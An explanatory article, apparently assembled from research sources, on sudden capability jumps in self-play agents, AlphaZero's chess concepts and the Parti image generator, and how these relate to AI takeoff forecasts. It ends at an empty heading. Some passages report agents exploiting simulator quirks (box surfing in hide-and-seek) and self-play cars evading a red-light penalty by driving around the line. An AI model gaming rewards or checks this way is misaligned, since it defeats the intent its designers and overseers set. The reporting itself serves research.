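# Abrupt appearance of capabilities in game agents, multi-agent reinforcement learning and image generators

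## What counts as an abrupt capability and why it bears on takeoff

An abrupt capability is an ability of an AI system whose measured level rises far faster than its earlier trend over a short span of training, model size or calendar time. Most of the writing on such jumps concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, but researchers have also reported them in game-playing agents and image generators. Forecasters care about these jumps because nobody knows whether AI will follow its existing trend or leap ahead of it during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

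In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, boxes and ramps. After about 100 million games, the seekers began using the ramps to jump into the hiders' shelters, although the agents' reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tracked its neural network through a million updates. The network had almost no preference among opening moves for the first 25,000 updates, then adopted the standard ones over roughly the next 30,000.

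Yu, Xu and colleagues at Google built an image generator, Parti, in four sizes (*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, 2022). They asked each for a picture of a green sign at the edge of the Grand Canyon with the words "Very Deep Learning" on it, and only the largest got the lettering right.

### How the systems work

The hide-and-seek agents and AlphaZero both learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with success measured by a number called the reward. As the agent acts and receives rewards, the training procedure changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make actions that tend to bring more reward more likely. Each such update is a training step, and a checkpoint is the network as saved after a given step. In Baker and colleagues' game, the hiders earn +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see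 any of them, and the seekers earn the reverse.

Both systems also rely on self-play, in which an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, so a beginner faces other beginners and its opponents improve only as it does. In hide-and-seek, each side's new strategies also create problems for the other. Once the hiders build a fort, for example, the seekers need a way over its walls. Researchers call this sequence of tasks that competitors create for one another an autocurriculum.

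AlphaZero learns chess through a loop of self-play. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure then tries out continuations, running 800 simulations per move during training, and picks a move. The search makes the new games slightly better than the ones the network has been learning from. Training brings the network's outputs closer to the moves and results of those games, and every 1,000 steps the updated network starts producing the games. A small improvement in the network therefore gives it better games to learn from, which helps it improve again.

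Chess strength has a standard unit, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points gives a score of 10/11, or about 91%. McGrath and colleagues had AlphaZero at training step 64,000 play its step-32,000 version from sharp, tactical openings. The later version won 82.3% of the games and drew 13.6%, for a score of 89.1%, which corresponds to a lead of about 365 points. Steady progress in Elo looks steeper in the middle than at the ends when plotted as a score. A program that climbs from 400 points below a fixed opponent to 400 above it, in equal steps of 200, scores 9%, 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%.

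Parti treats drawing as a kind of translation from words into a vocabulary of picture fragments, called image tokens. A separate network, the image tokenizer, first learns a codebook of 8,192 tokens, so that a 32-by-32 grid of them can represent a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The text encoder turns the words and pieces of words in a prompt into numbers that the decoder can use. The decoder then picks 1,024 image tokens one at a time, based on the prompt and the tokens already chosen. The tokenizer turns the finished sequence into pixels, and a small extra network enlarges the result. Diffusion models, the main rival design when Parti appeared, don't use image tokens. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the text encoder's numbers. Parti has no special component for lettering, so it produces the words on the sign as part of the same sequence of tokens as the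 canyon behind it.

### What "emergent" means

People usually call a sudden ability "emergent", and the definition most people cite comes from work on language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As models grow, performance stays near random guessing until some threshold size and then climbs well above it. The paper's standard example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply.

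The threshold for an ability can vary between models. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters before they showed a comparable jump on a similar arithmetic test, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data could lower the threshold. Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

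"Emergent" also has a looser sense, and mixing the two causes much confusion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that every ability in deep learning is emergent in the sense that no programmer wrote it in. Programmers specify the network's structure and the training procedure, then have to find out what the trained network can do. An ability that is emergent in this sense can still develop gradually. The "emergent tool use" in the title of Baker and colleagues' paper is mainly of this sort, because nobody rewarded the agents for touching a ramp. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether they learned to do so suddenly.

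CSET also found gaps in the stricter definition. Read literally, "absent in small models, present in large ones" does not require suddenness. A professional basketball player has abilities they lacked at age five, but developed them through years of small improvements. Wei and colleagues plainly mean to exclude such cases, but only their remarks about thresholds and prediction do so. This matters for Parti, which has just four sizes to compare, the largest with nearly seven times as many parameters as the next. Illegible lettering at 3 billion parameters and correct lettering at 20 billion satisfy the literal definition whether the improvement in between was sudden or gradual.

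### Training steps, model size and calendar time

A capability can only be said to jump relative to the quantity it is plotted against. Wei and colleagues plot it against model scale, measured by parameter count or training computation, so each point on the graph is a different trained model. The hide-and-seek and AlphaZero results instead track progress within a training run, during which the network stays the same size, so the definition of emergence by model size does not apply to them.

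Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) discusses emergent abilities alongside "grokking", its example of a jump during training. Power and colleagues observed grokking in a network learning division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). The network reached perfect accuracy on its training problems long before its accuracy on unseen problems went from trivial to perfect.

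How sudden a change looks depends partly on the graph's axis. A commenter on the forum post *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* objects that grokking looks abrupt because the published graph has a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Suppose an ability improves gradually between step 300,000 and step 600,000 of a million-step run. The improvement fills 30% of the width of an ordinary axis, but only 5% of a logarithmic axis running from 1 to a million, where it looks almost vertical. Changes very early in a run are stretched instead, so they look more gradual. Graphs of model size nearly always have logarithmic axes too, so a rise that looks sudden on them may still involve several times as much computation.

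The remaining axis is calendar time, where progress means the best result any system in the field has achieved by a given date. Governments and companies experience progress on this axis, and claims about takeoff refer to it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, forecasts the dates when AI will fully automate coding and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

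### Continuous and discontinuous takeoff

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. By this measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online survey of the vocabulary, calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI arrives roughly along the path extrapolated from past progress, and discontinuous if it contains a jump equal to many years of earlier progress.

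The table uses an invented index of AI ability to show the difference. Before the table begins, the index had gained 10 points a year for decades in the first two rows and had doubled every year in the third.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and continuous | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Slow with a jump | 100 | 110 | 210 | 220 | 230 |
| Fast and continuous | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

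The second row gains 100 points in year 2, which is a discontinuity because it equals ten years of progress at the old rate. The third row gains 800 points in year 4 but has no discontinuity, because the doubling trend predicted that gain. The result therefore depends on which trend is chosen. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two figures of the third row would expect 500 in year 4 and would count the actual 1,600 as a discontinuity. AI Impacts admits to using judgment in choosing the trend, and there is no obvious way to avoid it.

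Speed and continuity are therefore different questions, though people often confuse them. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, describes continuity as a measure of surprise. Other definitions concern speed. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. "Slow" in Christiano's sense would still be the fastest growth in history, and *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff could finish sooner than a jumpy one, since AI would speed up AI research throughout instead of only near the end.

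The mathematics of that feedback shows how extreme continuous growth can get. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a common model in which *A* is the capability of AI and its rate of growth depends on its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

Growth is exponential when *r* = 1, but when *r* is above 1 the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. If *r* = 2, *k* = 0.1 per year and capability starts at 1, it reaches 2 after five years, 5 after eight, 10 after nine and 100 after 9.9. Hardly anyone thinks the real process would follow the curve to the end, because some limit would intervene. Anybody living through the last year would call it an explosion, yet the curve has no jump before the end. AI Impacts agrees that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, but says it could feel much like one.

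A jump in capability plotted against training or model size does not by itself count for or against a continuous takeoff. Someone would also have to show that the jump still appears on the axis used to measure takeoff. One LessWrong writer, who had long argued against a sudden takeoff, took Wei and colleagues' findings as evidence bearing on that debate, though not as settling it, in a post with the same title as their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

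This is hard for jumps within a training run. Baker and colleagues' standard run reached the hiders' defence against ramps in 34 hours. On a chart of the field's progress by year, the entire run is a single point, so any jumps within it are invisible.

When an ability jumps with model size, how suddenly it arrives depends on how quickly developers scale up. Suppose an ability goes from hopeless to reliable while training computation grows fourfold. If the field's largest training runs also grow fourfold a year, the change takes a year, and anyone who tests the models in between will see it coming. If a company increases its computation tenfold at once, the whole change appears in a single release. A new design may also suddenly raise the field's best score, even if performance doesn't jump during training or with size.

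Abruptness also depends on the measure chosen. AI Impacts sets aside cases in which a measure starts from zero, because any first step then equals infinitely many years of past progress. For example, when the first Xootr, a brand of kick scooter, left the factory, the world's total rose from none to one, which was not a major technological change. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent and then present, so it also starts from zero. Ramp use and legible lettering can look infinitely abrupt for the same reason. To bear on takeoff, they would have to move some broader measure that already had a history of progress.

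## Behaviour observed during training: tool use in multi-agent hide-and-seek

In the hide-and-seek experiment, skills appeared one after another over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues built the game in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. Agents can move, drag objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

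A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40% are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move, the hiders have time to run away or move objects, and no agent earns a reward. After that, the visibility reward applies, along with a penalty for going too far outside the play area. According to OpenAI's account of the project, each agent acts on its own observations and memory, and gets no information about objects behind it or out of its line of sight.

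During training, each agent also has a value estimate, a running prediction of the reward still to come. When a game goes better than predicted, the training procedure makes the actions that led to that result more likely. An agent therefore learns a trick only after it has, at least occasionally, performed it by accident and done better than expected.

### The six phases

At first the agents move at random. The seekers soon learn to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games the hiders learn to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and locking them there. The seekers have no effective counter for the next 75 million games. Then they learn to push a ramp against the fort, run up it and jump in. After about 10 million more games the hiders learn to prevent this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them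 before building.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last phase, because the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. But after a total of about 380 million games, the seekers began "surfing", in which a seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, gets onto the box and rides it to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box, including the ones they didn't need, before they finished building.

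Two other papers, both from 2023, report the early phases in the same order. *SRL*, which describes a different large-scale training system, reports the same first four phases, from chasing to locking ramps, in a re-run of the game. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* also reports four stages, in a smaller version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Neither list includes surfing.

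### Missing incentives

Early in training, the hiders are out in the open, and a seeker finds them fastest by going straight for them. Pushing a ramp around then wastes time, so training, if anything, makes it rarer. Once the hiders can shut themselves in, chasing no longer works, and a seeker that uses a ramp to get over the wall receives a reward of +1 instead of −1 for as long as it keeps a hider in view. The ramp is now very useful to the seekers, although neither the ramp nor the scoring rule has changed. Once seekers use ramps this way, the hiders lose reward by leaving one unguarded, so they start to benefit from locking it away. After they have done that, the seekers' best way in is to use the remaining loose boxes.

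This is the autocurriculum, which *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) calls "exploration by exploitation" because the agents find new strategies just by pursuing reward. An agent training alone on a fixed task has no further reason to improve once it has mastered it.

A skill can appear late and suddenly because agents had no incentive to use it earlier. The agents start using ramps only when ramps become useful. A graph of ramp use during training would stay flat for a long time and then rise, but the flat part would not show how hard the skill is to learn.

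A missing incentive explains only part of the delay. Baker and colleagues' timings roughly separate the time before a strategy could increase the agents' reward from the time they then took to find it.

| Strategy | Team | Incentive exists from (millions of games) | Strategy appears at | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forts | Hiders | near 0 | 25 | about 25 |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 25 | 100 | 75 |
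| Ramp defence | Hiders | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 110 | 380 | 270 |

The split is crude because the first forts presumably had gaps, so the reward for climbing in must have grown over time instead of switching on at 25 million games. Still, the differences in the last column are large. For ramp defence, nearly all of the delay was spent waiting for the seekers, and the hiders already knew how to drag and lock objects. The seekers had a reason to surf from about 110 million games onward, but surfing appeared only after another 270 million.

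### Rare discoveries

The remaining delay comes from exploration. Baker and colleagues call the discovery of tool use "a difficult exploration problem", since only a long and specific sequence of actions changes the reward. Suppose a seeker acting more or less at random drags a ramp to the fort in one of every 1,000 games, has it facing the right way in one of every 50 of those, and then runs up it in one of every 20 of those. The whole sequence succeeds once in a million games. A ramp left halfway to the fort earns nothing extra, so the seeker has little to learn from until the sequence has succeeded a few times. Improvement can then be fast, because doubling the chance of each of the three steps makes the whole sequence eight times as common, which gives the seeker more successes to learn from.

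When a skill waits on luck, identical runs should also differ in whether they ever find it. If the chance of the lucky event is *p* per game, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* games is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in 50 million, the event has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a run of 50 million games.

Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) saw differences of this kind in *AutoDIME*. Kanitscheider was also a main author on the original experiment. They used a simplified game with a single ramp and enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres a side, which made agents less likely to stumble on a useful way of moving an object. All runs reached chasing and fort-building very soon. When the ramp and boxes started in random positions, only 60% of runs reached ramp use and only 25% reached ramp defence.

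Another network, the teacher, then chose where the ramp and boxes started. It was rewarded for picking layouts that the agents hadn't yet figured out. One version looked for layouts where the agents' value estimates turned out wrong, and another for layouts where two separately trained value estimates disagreed. Every run with either teacher reached ramp use, and ramp defence appeared in 100% of runs with the first and 89% with the second. The rules and the agents' rewards stayed the same, and only the situations in which the agents practised changed, so the earlier runs that stalled must have stalled largely because the lucky sequence was too rare.

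With random layouts, hiders learned to defend against ramps in fewer than half of the runs where seekers had learned to use them, even though the seekers' attacks gave the hiders an incentive to do so. The ten million games that ramp defence took to appear may therefore have been unusually few.

The subgame study set up the ramp problem with the incentive present from the first game. It trained one seeker against a hider with a fixed strategy and rewarded the seeker for using the ramp to get into the room. The study used the task to test methods that choose an agent's practice situations, so exploration was evidently still an obstacle with the incentive in place.

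OpenAI also trained agents without hiding or seeking, giving them a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely visited. The first version of the bonus counted only the positions of the boxes, and the agents moved boxes about in a seemingly undirected way. When the bonus covered more of the surroundings, the agents made even less purposeful-looking use of objects. Neither version led them to build forts. Tool use in hide-and-seek apparently needed both pressure from opponents and enough games for agents to discover useful actions by chance.

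*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the lab MirroS, describes a version of hide-and-seek that nearly removes the discovery problem by using agents built on large pretrained models, of the general kind behind chatbots. The agents saw the game through computer-generated video. After each round they wrote down what had worked and what had gone wrong in a "playbook" that the next round's agents inherited. They began building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games, whereas Baker and colleagues' agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games respectively. MirroS presents this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, comparing four rounds of play with the millions needed in conventional reinforcement learning. But the four rounds don't include pretraining, during which the models had already learned what ramps are for. They may also have been trained on accounts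 of the original experiment, which is famous. Still, the contrast fits the idea that the seekers in the earlier experiment spent most of their 75 million games discovering that ramps could get them over walls.

### Scale and randomness

Whether the phases appeared depended on the batch size Baker and colleagues used in training. Their standard set-up updated the network using batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 32,000, agents needed about as many games to reach ramp defence, but more hours. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it. The paper states that these runs never converged, while OpenAI's account says only that they didn't reach the phase in the allotted number of games, so they might have reached it eventually.

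Large batches plausibly help with rare discoveries. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), an earlier project with simulated wrestlers and footballers, used very large batches to reduce the noise in each update and to aid exploration. If a useful accident occurs in one of every 20,000 stretches of play, a batch of 64,000 contains about three examples. A batch of 8,000 usually contains none, so most updates are driven by noise. This would give batch size a threshold of its own. Someone who compared only the runs with batches of 16,000 and 32,000 would see ramp defence appear when the batch size doubled.

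Baker and colleagues found that fewer phases emerged when the layouts varied less, and that cruder strategies sometimes took their place, such as hiders running around with a box as a movable shield. The usual explanation, given by Kanitscheider and Edwards, is that among many random layouts, a small fraction will happen to make the next skill easy to find, for example because a ramp starts right beside a wall. More variety does not always bring skills on sooner, however. In Bansal and colleagues' penalty shoot-out, the kicker never learned to kick when both the ball and the players started in widely varying places, so the researchers had to begin with little variation and increase it as the agents improved.

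### How sudden were the changes?

The timings above show when each strategy appeared, not how fast it spread. A skill can appear late and still develop gradually. The evidence that these strategies spread suddenly is weaker than the list of six phases suggests.

Team reward is not a reliable sign that agents have learned a new skill. Every +1 for the hiders is a −1 for the seekers, so the reward shows which team is ahead and stays flat if both improve equally. Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward need not start rising when it learns a new skill. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the ramps away, probably because both teams were still getting better at things they could already do. Elo-style ratings against earlier versions would show overall improvement, but OpenAI points out that they don't show whether it came from learning a new skill or improving an old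 one.

Baker and colleagues therefore measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they had locked, both during the preparation phase and by the end of the game. These statistics change as the strategies change. For instance, the hiders lock more boxes during preparation when they learn to build. But many of the curves rise or fall gradually over tens of millions of games, and the researchers drew the lines that divide them into phases.

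The boundaries between phases are imprecise. The intervals reported in the paper add up to about 110 million games before ramp defence, but in the batch-size experiments the standard set-up took 132.3 million games to reach the same phase. This difference of about 22 million games is more than twice the reported 10 million between ramp use and ramp defence, so it would be unwise to rely on the 10 million figure.

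Averaging can also hide a jump. Kanitscheider and Edwards plot ramp movement averaged over at least eight runs. When agents learn to use ramps in only 60% of runs, and at different times, the average can rise gradually to a middling level even if ramp movement jumps in each successful run. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by showing each run as well as the average, though they have only three runs.

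How abrupt a new skill looks also depends on what researchers measure in the agent. Kanitscheider and Edwards observed, anecdotally, that when a new skill emerges, the value estimates shift rapidly in most situations. The agents' choice of actions often changes substantially only at a few key moments, such as when a seeker picks up a ramp. A plot of the value estimates would therefore probably show a jump, while a plot of behaviour averaged over the whole game might show only a modest change.

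### Surfing and the limits of the skills

Box surfing is the most striking phase and the most specific to this simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and this MuJoCo setup allows that even when the agent isn't touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) accordingly treats hide-and-seek as a case of agents exploiting bugs. It also reports that early builds had no outer boundary, so a hider could in principle have escaped by running away forever.

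With more realistic physics, the run would presumably have ended with ramp defence, as Baker and colleagues had expected. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* states that autocurricula can in theory produce innovations without end, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and by what the agents can learn. The hide-and-seek environment allowed six phases, the last two of which depended on an unintended quirk of the physics.

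The skills were also narrow. Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had trained on the exploration bonus. Hide-and-seek training helped slightly on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in the right order, and placing boxes according to a plan. It did slightly worse than the exploration bonus on a test of counting objects. The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object, which is close to what the hiders had been doing for hundreds of millions of games. The hide-and-seek agents ended up no better at this than agents trained from scratch, and they learned more slowly.

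OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be adapted to other tasks with a little further training. The change at 25 million games made the agents better at building forts in hide-and-seek but only slightly better at building in general.

### Sumo, soccer and Capture the Flag

Other experiments with competing agents support the distinction between missing incentives and rare discoveries, though few of them measured how suddenly a skill arrived. In Bansal and colleagues' games, four-legged and humanoid figures wrestled, raced past each other or took penalties. The incentive to win was there from the start, but an untrained humanoid can't stand up, let alone push an opponent out of a ring, and Bansal and colleagues call its chance of winning by random actions "minuscule". They dealt with this by adding a temporary reward for basics such as standing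 and moving forward. The reward at time *t* was

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{I}[t=T]\,R$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the reward for the basics, *R* is the reward for winning or losing, and the bracketed condition means that *R* counts only at the final moment *T*. The weight *α* fell steadily to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

The agents went on to learn ducking, tackling and feinting, which the temporary reward did not cover. Agents that received this reward throughout training did worse, and in sumo they learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. Bansal and colleagues describe the finished behaviours and plot how often one agent beats another, but they don't report when each skill appeared, so the study can't show whether ducking appeared abruptly. It does show that a small reward early in training can help agents make a discovery they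 would otherwise almost never make.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained simulated soccer players and saw them progress from random movement to chasing the ball and eventually to signs of cooperation. As in hide-and-seek, the behaviours appeared in a sequence, which is compatible with either gradual or sudden change. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) trained its players in three stages, from one player alone with the ball to two against two. During the last stage, one of its measures of teamwork dropped sharply and then rose steadily for the rest of training. In the earlier study, the corresponding measure rose initially and then fell for the rest of training. Two research groups studying the same sport got curves of different shapes, which is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from the shape of any one curve.

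*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) contains the most detailed record of behaviour over time. The researchers trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to carry off the other's flag. They used an automatic method to sort the agents' play across 450,000 games into 32 kinds of behaviour and counted how often each occurred. Early in training, agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base was most prominent near the end.

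The behaviours seem to have risen and fallen gradually, overlapping in time, rather than appearing in separate, abrupt steps. A change in incentives was also behind one of them, home defence. The training process adjusted the agents' rewards for specific game events to help them win more matches. Late in training it had doubled the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag, and home defence became more frequent at about that time. Discovery mattered here as well, since a simpler agent rewarded only for winning matches learned nothing.

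Agents also learned about the game bit by bit. Jaderberg and colleagues checked which of 200 facts about the state of play they could read off an agent's internal activity. The agent learned facts about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging opponents or what its teammate was doing.

### Driving

More recently, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to traffic rather than games. In its simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, all controlled by copies of one network. Over a full training run they cover 1.6 billion kilometres without seeing a human drive. The resulting network beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks.

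Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested checkpoints from the run on a road where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. They measured experience in state transitions, each a single vehicle's move from one moment to the next. After 100 million transitions, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. At five billion, vehicles had begun to merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually failed. At ten billion, the leftmost vehicles sometimes succeeded, and at 100 billion all vehicles merged reliably. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without lights, required about a trillion transitions.

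This is the clearest case of gradual improvement among the self-play studies. Vehicles succeeded from the easy lanes before the hard ones, and they succeeded some of the time before they succeeded every time. However, the last two checkpoints in the merging test are a factor of ten apart, or about 20 hours of training at the speed Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report, so a sudden change between them would not show. The reward probably helps to explain the gradual improvement, since from the first day of training vehicles benefit from reaching a destination and avoiding a crash. Even one successful lane change helps a driver, whereas a seeker gains nothing from moving a ramp halfway to the fort.

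Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with much weaker results. The network that drove better by their count of collisions scored 29 out of 100 on one standard benchmark, where Gigaflow had scored 93. It was about a tenth of the size and had trained on 57 years of simulated driving against Gigaflow's 9,500, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause. The study doesn't follow skills through training, but it does show what happens when an incentive never appears.

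The cars learned to turn from the correct lane in all but one of 128 test situations, but they did not learn that a stop line means they should give way. Sisask and colleagues had not penalised crossing one, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are far more common in Tartu. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the lines from the cars changed who yielded in only one encounter. The cars had found a way to get past one another that worked among copies of the same network and made no detectable use of the stop lines.

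The simulator penalised running a red light only when a car crossed a line spanning its own lane. Some cars avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the line, a trick similar to box surfing in hide-and-seek. Sisask and colleagues propose larger networks, longer training and better-designed rewards. Longer training alone seems unlikely to make cars obey stop signs, since nothing in the reward encourages them to stop at an empty junction.

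## Probes inside a network during training: chess concepts in AlphaZero

Most of the self-play studies above recorded only what the agents did. But a network can change internally for a long time before its behaviour changes, so a sudden new behaviour might be the last step of a gradual process. McGrath and colleagues looked for such hidden progress in AlphaZero. At many checkpoints in a run of one million training steps, they tested which facts about a chess position they could recover from the network's internal activity. AlphaZero is a good subject because it never trained on human games (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026), so it can't have copied any human chess concepts in its network from people.

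### How the probes work

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers called activations, 256 for each of the board's 64 squares. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. "Does the player to move have both bishops?" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" gives a score for how freely a side's pieces can move. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions, and wrote another 116 themselves.

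They then trained a separate probe for each concept, block and checkpoint. A probe is a simple model that estimates the value of a concept from the activations. For a concept with a range of values, the estimate is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

where **z** is the list of activations, **w** gives each activation a weight and *b* is a constant. Training the probe means finding the weights and the constant that minimise

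$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\hat{c}_n - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\right)$$

where *c<sub>n</sub>* is the true value of the concept in position *n*, and *N* is usually 100,000 positions from human games. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights, with a strength set by *λ*, and pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which is why researchers call such a probe sparse. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero.

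McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on positions it had not trained on, using

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. Suppose the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the probe estimates 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so *r*² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score was twice the accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

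The test positions were the same for every checkpoint, so a higher score at a later checkpoint means that the network has changed. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on the network's input, the bare description of the board, and trained others to predict random numbers, to check that 16,384 activations were not enough to fit anything. Probes could predict the number of pieces on each side from the input and from every block throughout training, so a high score for that concept is not evidence of learning.

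### The first 60,000 steps

Probe scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, which combines all its other rules. The probe score for this assessment started to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onward, probes could estimate the assessment from the tenth block with an *r*² above 0.75.

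McGrath and colleagues also examined the network's value output, its estimate of how the game will end. They fitted a formula that predicts this output from a handful of concepts,

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b)$$

where **c** lists the concept values and the tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The size of each weight shows how closely the network's verdict follows that concept. Material, the total worth of a side's pieces, was the first concept to receive a substantial weight, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. When the formula included only piece counts, the weights approached the values that chess beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight, after 128,000 steps.

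The network's policy output, which gives each possible move a probability, also changed quickly. The move 1.e4, in which White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, went from one option among twenty to an established choice within 10,000 steps. The combined probability of Black's four standard replies to it rose from 20%, the share that any four of twenty equally likely moves would have, to 80%. In the position after both sides had advanced their king's pawns, two different second moves for White rose in probability at the same time, then one fell almost as quickly.

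| Training steps | Change | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of what material is worth | Value output |
| From about 32,000 | Many concepts become easier to read | Probes |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings replace near-random ones | Policy output |
| 60,000–1,000,000 | Opening play changes slowly | Policy output |

The order makes sense given how AlphaZero learns. In the first self-play games both sides move almost at random, so a good opening hardly affects who wins. Once the network has learned that losing a rook is bad, the search starts to choose moves that win pieces, and the opening begins to affect the result. McGrath and colleagues suggest that standard openings bring a tangible advantage only once the network knows enough about piece values. Similarly, ramps in hide-and-seek were useless to the seekers until the hiders built forts. The training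 loop may then have accelerated the change, because the search spends more time on moves the network already rates as likely, and the network trains on the moves the search visits most.

Leftover random games are unlikely to explain the flat start. The store of training positions begins with a million positions from such games, but each step uses 4,096 positions, so the network gets through that many in fewer than 250 steps. By step 25,000, newer versions of the network had taken over generating games 25 times. McGrath and colleagues expect that the openings would have appeared earlier or later if these updates had been more or less frequent, but they studied only the settings that had produced the strongest player.

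### Linear and logarithmic training time

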